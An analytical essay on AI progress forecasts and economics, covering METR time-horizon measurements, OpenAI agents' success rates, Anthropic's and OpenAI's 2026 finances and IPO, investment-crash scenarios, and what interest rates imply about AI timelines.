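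Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses the companies' data to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compared these estimates with predictions from benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmark predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his estimate, and six hours for Google, 41 times his estimate.

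Some of this gap may come from timing different people. METR's contractors see each task for the first time, like a freelancer or a new employee, while a researcher at OpenAI may have worked on the same code for years. Naam notes that experts may be as much as ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume an expert and the full tenfold difference applies, the gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold. At METR's latest doubling time, AI would close these smaller gaps in six or seven months, and the full 33- or 41-fold gap in about a year and a half.

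Ambiguous requests also have a large effect on an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are unclear or impossible, or because a tool breaks. An AI with Mythos Preview's curve would then have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon would fall from 4 hours to 1 hour, even though the AI would be no less capable, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 16 hours to 11. If 18% of requests failed this way, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

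Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. The exact multiple of 33 still deserves little weight, because a small change in the allowance can change it a lot. But unclear requests are part of real work, and a good colleague would ask what they meant, so some of these failures reflect a weakness in the AI.

Naam also claims that real task lengths are growing much more slowly than forecasts assumed. Whether that is true depends on which success rate is used. The table applies the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's four percentages, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

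| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 23% | 2 hours 50 minutes | 14 hours | 4.9 times |

The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 50% success doubled about every five months, slower than METR's latest trend but faster than the original seven months. The length they could complete with 80% success barely changed. The top row is the least certain, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the four percentages. If that row is roughly right, the agents have become much more likely to succeed at long jobs but only slightly more dependable on short ones, which would be a serious problem for a company that wanted to leave its research to them.

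Trends in agents' success rates are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in those choices, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The success rate could rise if researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of it, or fall if they start trusting agents with vaguer and harder work.

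The scoring also has problems. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, estimated how long a person would have taken, and left out uncertain outcomes. A classifier might accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that seem complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

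Naam's comparison weakens the forecast from Lifland and colleagues less than it might seem to, because their simpler methods extrapolate trends in research taste, uplift or the share of tasks that AI does, and none requires an AI to work alone for months. An agent that often fails can still be very useful if a researcher can quickly tell good results from bad ones. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus a mid-career engineer's help. The poll is small, but its result would be surprising if the agents were useful only for 16-minute jobs.

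Tests can also understate progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez cites METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been improving much faster, even though AI has started solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, its score can barely rise even if the model improves.

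### Work that needs human judgement

METR's November update included tasks that a computer can't score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the first result is directly relevant to how close AI is to replacing researchers.

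AI performance dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be too badly written to maintain.

OpenAI's researchers see similar weaknesses. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they think AI is still worse than they are at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining specialist agreed that people were better at picking ideas, but was not at all sure this would last long.

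METR's "expenditure horizon" compares AI with human researchers by cost. It is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement, and AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial in July 2026 based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

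The people had already made the training over 20 times faster, so few easy improvements were left. Still, AI fell behind as the budget grew, which counts against the idea that a company can buy as much research as it wants by running more agents. The newest models in the trial that made progress were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and more recent models may do much better.

There are signs that the judgement of OpenAI's models is improving. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said that the main idea came from a person but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited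 people with every idea they named for both models.

### From AI research to every other job

A company that automated all of its AI research would not necessarily have an AI that was good at everything else, but Lifland and colleagues expect it to get one soon afterward. The AI Futures Project's model, as Tadepalli describes it, treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as another milestone of AI research. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to build AIs that learn new fields quickly. People show that such learning is possible, since a lawyer can become an expert after hundreds of cases rather than millions.

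AI research also involves judgement. A SAR would have to choose good experiments, notice misleading results and know when to abandon a project. An AI that did this better than the best human researchers would already have overcome some of the weaknesses that METR found, and the method that fixed them might well help in other professions too.

Tadepalli thinks the real disagreement about superintelligence is over whether test results carry over to real work. Skeptics point to the shortage of data and checkable answers in other fields. He finds it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear measure of success, will hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to enter the debate.

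Contract drafting shows why the doubt is reasonable. A badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until the parties fall out five years later. A thousand copies of an AI could draft 50,000 contracts a year, which would solve the shortage of examples, but nobody would know for years which drafts were good. Expert lawyers could grade them in the meantime, but the AI would then learn to write what those lawyers approve of. TED-AI requires an AI that is better than those lawyers, and this training might not produce one.

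A SAR could try to get around the delay by building a realistic simulation of commercial disputes. Current agents are poor at related work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A SAR would by definition be much better at the programming, but it would still need to learn how real disputes go.

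How long this takes depends on how far AI's abilities in other fields lag behind its abilities in software, and on whether faster AI research would speed up progress in those fields. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields, at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some profession is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach today's software level, which takes two years at 3.6 months per doubling. If a SAR made progress in that profession five times as fast, the two years would shrink to less than five months, but if progress depended on waiting for real cases to finish, the SAR might save little time.

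This step greatly affects the forecasts. Suppose someone thinks SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, and that if it does, TED-AI has a 70% chance of following before the year ends. Their chance of TED-AI before 2028 is then 49%, near the middle of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave. Someone who agrees about SAR but gives the second step only a 20% chance would put TED-AI before 2028 at 14%.

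## Whether revenue is catching up with spending

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is far below the biggest hyperscalers' capital spending, but it is growing much faster. The two companies took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $108 billion a year and more than five times as much as a year earlier. The four biggest hyperscalers are on course to make roughly $700 billion of capital investments in 2026 and, according to The Business Times, nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

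### What the developers earn and lose

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, so it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from documents it showed investors on 10 November, which Jin describes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The 2025 results in the table are from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), and Anthropic's first-quarter loss is from Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). The adjusted results leave out some costs, notably the shares employees receive as pay.

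| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue | Adjusted result per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of over $8 billion | Loss of about $1.75 | – |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | Loss of 36 cents | Loss of about 12 cents |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million | Profit of 8 cents | Profit of 19 cents |
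| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million | Loss of 3 cents | Profit of 15 cents |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | – | – | Loss of $1.50 |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $10 billion | – | – | Loss of $1.09 |

OpenAI's adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the two quarters, although it fell as a share of revenue. Its costs grew by about $4.1 billion while its revenue grew by $3.3 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra costs. If that continued, OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue would keep shrinking, but the company would never break even.

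Anthropic spent $2.4 billion running Claude for paying customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That leaves 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and the fees of the cloud companies that resell Claude. Persuasion's claim that developers sell access for less than it costs to provide therefore looks wrong for Anthropic as a whole, though some customers may still pay less than it costs to serve them.

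Most of Anthropic's computing power goes to research and internal use, and the company can't easily cut back. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. If half of all research spending counted as a cost of keeping customers, the 85 cents would fall to about 55. Half is an arbitrary share, but some research spending is clearly a cost of keeping customers.

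### What "adjusted" and "annualised" leave out

OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss is an adjusted figure and Anthropic's $567 million is not, so comparing them understates the difference between the companies. On the adjusted measure, Anthropic made 15 cents per dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.09. OpenAI's full operating loss is probably larger than $10.9 billion, since such adjustments usually remove costs.

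Pay in shares uses no cash, but it shrinks existing shareholders' stake in the company. It also helps explain why Anthropic returned to a loss. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones. But Anthropic's adjusted margins imply that its adjusted profit rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, so the costs left out of adjusted profit must have grown from about $1.2 billion to $3.1 billion. Without that increase, Anthropic would have reported another operating profit.

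Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of its business because most of it is an accounting charge. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was the charge, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge comes mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If investors lend a company $1 billion this way and the company's value then triples, the notes are worth about $3 billion and the company records a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

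Anthropic had used up little of its investors' money by the end of June. It had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz). In the first half of the year it took in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That surplus may not last, because Anthropic has begun buying chips instead of only renting them.

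"Annualised" revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI said its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, although the whole quarter's revenue works out at only $40 billion a year. If it used the usual method, it earned about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in July and August. The jump may be the start of faster growth, or it may come from customers trying GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Annualising September's revenue means assuming that those customers will all keep spending at the same rate.

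In September, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at about $50 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains that investors had tried to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Claude and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic counts $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. For some partner sales, OpenAI counts only its own share, which would be $80 in this example. Profit is the same either way, but Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies.

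### Whether growth slowed after the second quarter

Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, while OpenAI's picked up. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives both companies' quarterly growth rates. The table also shows how many times larger each company's revenue would be after a year at that rate.

| | Growth in Q2 | If it lasted a year | Growth in Q3 | If it lasted a year |
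|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144% | 35-fold | 47% | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI | 18% | 1.9-fold | 49% | 5-fold |
| Both together | 75% | 9.5-fold | 48% | 4.8-fold |

The two companies together added $8.7 billion of revenue in the third quarter, slightly more than the $7.9 billion they added in the second. Growth slowed only in percentage terms, and from a rate that no company could have sustained for long.

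In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd found that the leading developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The third quarter's 4.8-fold rate is about the same as in 2025, so growth seems to have returned to its earlier pace after an unusually fast spring. The comparison is rough because Todd may have measured revenue differently.

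Todd also asked what would happen once Anthropic earned most of the revenue. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, but part of Anthropic's growth came from taking market share, which has to stop eventually. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned 63% of the two companies' revenue and grew at a rate of 4.6-fold a year, closer to OpenAI's old pace than to its own. If this continues, it would suggest that the acceleration in early 2026 came partly from Anthropic overtaking OpenAI.

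### Too few chips or too few customers?

Todd expected a shortage of computing power to slow Anthropic down, and signs of one had appeared by April. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reported that month that frequent outages were driving away some of Anthropic's business customers. The founder of Retool, a software company, preferred Claude but switched to OpenAI because Claude kept going down. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's latest chips rose 48% in two months, to $4.08.

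Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It has an incentive to say so because it is selling shares, but its purchases support the claim. It agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for chips and bought more at short notice, which would make little sense if the chips it already had were idle. In The Indian Express's *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, Tom Brown, who runs Anthropic's computing, calls the shortage "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

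However, the shortage is partly Anthropic's own choice. At most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of the year went to serving customers, so it could have served more by doing less research. It presumably thought better models would earn more later.

Some customers were also cutting back. According to Hindustan Times, Meta and Microsoft had been spending billions of dollars on Anthropic's models but began pushing staff towards in-house alternatives. Other companies limited what their engineers could spend. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, has risen tenfold since early August. Mowshowitz added that people disliked several of Anthropic's models that year, and he expected growth to pick up again after the better-received Opus 5.5.

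Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to its limit. But OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half while it was cutting prices, which is evidence against a limit on the whole market. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the rebound to those cuts, better models and more emphasis on agents. So Anthropic probably lost business both to its shortage of chips and to a stronger rival. The revenue figures don't show how much each contributed, since OpenAI gains the revenue whether a customer leaves Claude because of an outage or for a cheaper model.

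The fourth quarter may look different, since business spending on AI hardly grew in October, according to Ramp's data. Anthropic's amended filing included no revenue figure for that month.

### Whether Anthropic can pay what it has promised

The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, of which about $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The first year's bill roughly equals a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can pay it even if growth disappoints, because it had $132 billion in June and has since raised $79.4 billion by selling shares.

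The bills after the first year are harder to cover. They total $378 billion from October 2027 through the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 59 cents on computing per dollar of revenue. For that share to hold, revenue would have to reach nearly $200 billion a year, almost three times the third quarter's annualized pace. It would reach that level in about two years if it grew 15% a quarter, a third of the latest rate.

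This is much less than the tenfold growth that Zitron thinks OpenAI and Anthropic need, partly because it covers only Anthropic and only the contracts it has already signed. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than those contracts provide. But Anthropic can cancel some of them, including the SpaceX deal, which it can leave from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. The commitments look affordable if growth slows, but they would become dangerous if it stopped.

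Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and many customers have no long-term contract, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Those without one can reduce their spending at any time, but Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power until the 2030s.

### The hyperscalers' accounts

Only Microsoft and Amazon disclose their AI revenue. The Business Times puts their combined total at $60–70 billion a year, against about $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Even spread over five years, the 2026 purchases would cost about $80 billion a year, which is more than the revenue before counting electricity, staff or earlier purchases.

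Much of the equipment bought in 2026 has not had time to earn anything, and some of it serves customers who aren't using AI. Both points favour the hyperscalers, but some of their AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay partly with investors' money. Because of these payments, adding the hyperscalers' AI revenue to the developers' $108 billion would count some of the same dollars twice.

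According to one estimate in The Business Times, current and planned AI investment would need about $2.5 trillion of AI revenue a year to pay for itself, more than the whole technology sector earns today. If the two developers' revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would reach that level in about two years. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI did a large share of the work they now pay people to do. Someone who expects AI to match the best human experts by 2030 may find this plausible. Someone with longer timelines would conclude that the hyperscalers must either wait much longer for returns or invest much less.

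### What customers get for their money

Sceptics often quote a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study from July 2025, which found that 95% of organisations saw no measurable positive return on their investment after six months. Six months is a short time to reorganise a company around a new tool. Real returns can also be hard to measure. If a law firm's staff finish their drafts an hour earlier and go home, its accounts will show no benefit.

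The study is also too old to be good evidence about current models. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and twelve times that a year later, and most of the later revenue came from models that were less than six months old. Customers are therefore spending mostly on products that did not exist at the time of the study, and their returns may have improved a lot since then.

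Growth in customers' spending is indirect evidence that they find AI useful. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) also reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before.

Companies can still overspend on AI for a while, particularly if they reward employees for using a lot of it. OnlyCFO says that AI has quickly become the largest expense at every company, which is an exaggeration, and isn't sure that most customers are getting faster revenue growth or lower costs in return. Some purchases may not come from ordinary users. According to Asianet Newsable, other developers pay for Anthropic's models and use the answers to train their own, and the filing doesn't include a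 figure for this revenue. Anthropic is trying to stop the practice and would lose some sales if it succeeded.

### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell in several stages during the autumn. On 8 October, the day OpenAI's lower annualised revenue became public, two large chip-stock funds lost 2–3%. In the month to 23 October, an index of American chipmakers fell 14% and CoreWeave lost more than 38%. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it gave them details of its finances.

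Anthropic's share sale went well despite the falling market. It sold shares at $83 on 18 November, above its original range of $70–78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. By the time CNA reported on the deepening rout the following week, the share price had fallen to $74, reducing Anthropic's market value from about $1.75 trillion to $1.34 trillion in a few days.

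The share price did not rise during those days, even though Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out then. A share's price reflects what investors think the company's future profits are worth today, which depends on competition, costs and interest rates as well as on what AI can do.

A rise in interest rates alone can sharply reduce a company's value. A profit of $100 in ten years' time is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5% and $56 at 6%, a drop of 9% even if expectations of AI don't change. This hurts AI companies more than most because so much of their expected profit is far in the future. CNA mentioned soaring bond yields at the start of November. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* says the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had shaken the company.

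The October falls are better evidence of doubts about AI revenue. One came on the day of disappointing news from OpenAI, and the cut in Anthropic's valuation followed news that its growth had slowed. Even these show only that investors had expected more, since a company can triple its revenue and still lose half its market value if investors were counting on tenfold growth.

Lenders are harder to alarm than shareholders, because they lose money only if the borrower can't repay, but some have started to worry. Investors use credit default swaps to insure themselves against a company's failure to pay its debts. Weekly trading in swaps on seven AI-linked companies rose from an average of $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. Traders watch the price of insuring Oracle's debt especially closely, because Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. Heavy trading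 doesn't prove that lenders expect defaults, since those who have just bought a lot of new bonds may simply want insurance. The hyperscalers issued $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic was still able to borrow $63 billion from banks and private lenders in a single week that autumn. Its bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and Mowshowitz put the yield on its riskier debt at about 8.5%. Lenders evidently see a real risk of default but expect to be repaid.

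According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. It said that complicated and circular financing made trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. It also thought some share prices were still too high even after falling, because they depended on AI earning the profits that investors expected.

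## How a fall in investment would change the dates, and why the two can come apart

If investors stopped funding AI, progress would slow, but probably not at once. Companies use the money to order chips, and then have to find buildings and electricity for them. They use some of the computing power to train models and much of the rest to try out ideas. Better models come at the end of this chain, so a cut in funding may take a year or more to affect them.

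Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concluded that computing power, investment and energy use could all keep growing exponentially until 2030, but listed investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing power, and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. If companies could no longer afford that growth, they would have to rely more on better algorithms.

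A lack of electricity or local opposition can hold AI companies back more than a lack of money. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in November 2025 that the company might end up with chips it couldn't plug in. The Business Times reports that local opposition blocked or delayed roughly $200 billion of data centre projects in the first half of 2026. While a company is waiting for electricity, a smaller chip budget may make no difference to its research.

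### How long the delay might be

Suppose AI needs ten more doublings on some measure of capability to reach a milestone. If each doubling takes four months, it gets there in 40 months. Now suppose funding falls so much that compute doubles every 18 months instead of every six. The delay depends on how much of AI's progress comes from growth in compute.

| Share of progress that comes from compute growth | Pace after the cut | Time for ten doublings |
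|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 40 months |
| Half | Two-thirds | 60 months |
| 90% | 40% | 100 months |
| All | One-third | 120 months |

In the second row, for example, half of the progress continues at full speed and the other half at a third of its old speed, so overall progress is two-thirds as fast as before.

It is tempting to credit compute with half of progress and algorithms with the rest. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a shortage would slow both. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this point. With their estimates, it comes to roughly:

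growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experimental compute)

If both kinds of compute grow fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did between 2019 and 2025. If both grow only twofold a year, which is half the exponential rate, it doubles about every 14 months. Compute therefore drives all of the progress in this model. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers and let staff numbers keep growing, halving the growth rate of compute still cut the growth rate of time horizons by about 45%, which corresponds to the 90% row in the table.

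They tested part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used the same methods to train models of different sizes. Over a range of about four orders of magnitude in training compute, each tenfold increase made the time horizon roughly 2.8 times as long. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models and they tested only two families.

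One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person one working month in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them remains to be made when the slowdown begins. The delays would be longer still if returns to compute shrink as models grow, and there are hints of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models.

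These dates already look too late. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours in August 2025. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from there, they would have reached a 40-hour working week in early 2028, but models got there by November 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so better algorithms or AI help with research may now account for more of the progress. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that neither human nor AI labour would limit algorithmic progress. They say their model applies only until a software-only singularity begins, if one does.

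*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had predicted a milder effect. METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more work on algorithms to offset part of the slowdown. They also thought that once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have, AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period after AI has automated coding. In its model, the pace of progress depends on how much compute researchers have, not on how fast that amount is growing. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. Progress also speeds up as AI improves, and with the same compute it is ten times as fast at the TED-AI stage as at the Automated Coder stage. If a crash froze the number of chips, progress would therefore still accelerate. On these assumptions, a step that takes 12 months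 with compute doubling every six months would take about 17 months with no growth in compute, and a 24-month step would take 52.

A crash could delay the milestone by many years if it came while people still did most of the research, but it might cause little delay if AI were only a few months from the milestone.

### Why equipment already built would soften the blow

When a company goes bankrupt, its chips still work, and the new owner will keep them running as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity and staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, half of the computing power in use is less than seven months old and three-quarters is less than 14 months old. Even if nobody bought more chips, most of that computing power would last for at least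 another year or two.

Companies could also shift chips from experiments to final training runs. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a company in that position raised the training share to 50%, it could train its next model with five times as much compute without buying anything, an increase equal to a year of growth at the old rate.

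Shifting compute from experiments to training runs would leave 44% less for experiments and produce fewer new ideas for later models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that developers could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years this way. The slowdown it considers comes from longer lead times rather than a crash. It assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to the time needed to build the next increase.

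However, AI companies have to pay researchers as well as buy or rent chips. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic's revenue nearly covered its costs. If new funding stopped suddenly, OpenAI would have to cut its research much sooner than Anthropic, even if its suppliers' data centres were half empty. A richer competitor could then rent the chips cheaply and hire some of the researchers, so the industry as a whole would lose less research than OpenAI did.

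### What happened to the railways and the fibre networks

Investors can lose their money without the technology disappearing, as happened in the British railway mania and the American telecom boom. Railway investors were ruined in the 1840s, but trains kept running on the track they had funded. In the late 1990s, telecom companies put roughly $500 billion into networks. By 2002 the Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, had lost almost 80% of its value, and dozens of telecom companies had collapsed, but their fibre stayed in the ground for later companies to use.

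People who bought the bankrupt networks for cents on the dollar did very well. For example, a network that costs $10 billion to build and earns $100 million a year gives its builders a 1% return. If they go bankrupt and somebody else buys it for $500 million, the same earnings give the new owner a 20% return, and customers may not notice any difference.

Nadella said in an interview quoted in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* that companies would build too many data centres, as they overbuilt in the dotcom era.

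But these precedents are better evidence that people would keep using AI than that AI would keep improving. A railway is still useful if nobody extends it, whereas AI developers have relied on several times more compute every year. Chips also stop being profitable much sooner than track or fibre, so whoever buys them after a crash has less time to benefit. The buildings and power connections should last much longer, and could make it cheaper to start building again.

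A crash could happen even while AI models are still improving. *AI stocks could crash* suggests that investors might sell if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year, perhaps because businesses were slow to adopt the models. A recession could have the same effect.

### Why superintelligence might not make investors rich

If one company controls an AI that can do $1,000 worth of engineering for $5 of electricity, it can charge hundreds of dollars for that work. If three companies have equally good AIs, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to $5, and customers keep almost all of the benefit. The AI is just as capable in both cases. Open-weight models already cost 70–90% less than closed models of equal intelligence, according to research cited in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025).

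Governments might also intervene. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). A government that regarded superintelligence as a weapon could go much further by forbidding its sale or taking over the company, which would leave the developer with very little to sell despite its technical success.

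Investors might instead capture more than they do now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which automation redirects workers' wages to whoever controls the AI, and wealthier households control more of it. People who owned nothing would then lose the most. This result depends on who ends up controlling the AI, which can't be determined from a forecast of its abilities.

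### What interest rates reveal about timelines

Share prices are therefore a poor guide to when people expect superintelligence. The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) points out that an AI company could become very profitable by doing existing work slightly more cheaply than people do, without making the economy grow much faster. Government bonds avoid some of this ambiguity because they pay a fixed amount whichever company succeeds.

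Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would demand higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. A simplified version of the theory is:

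real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss"

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2 and investors raise their forecast of long-run growth from 2% to 5% a year, the real interest rate rises by six percentage points. "Doom" is human extinction and "bliss" is an end to scarcity, and savings are worthless after either.

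When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it, but their argument can't show which. Someone who thinks investors have overlooked AI could bet on rising interest rates, but could not infer from the low rates when AI will arrive.

The latest version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) examines how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved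 their median date for AGI earlier. On the simple theory, such news should have raised yields.

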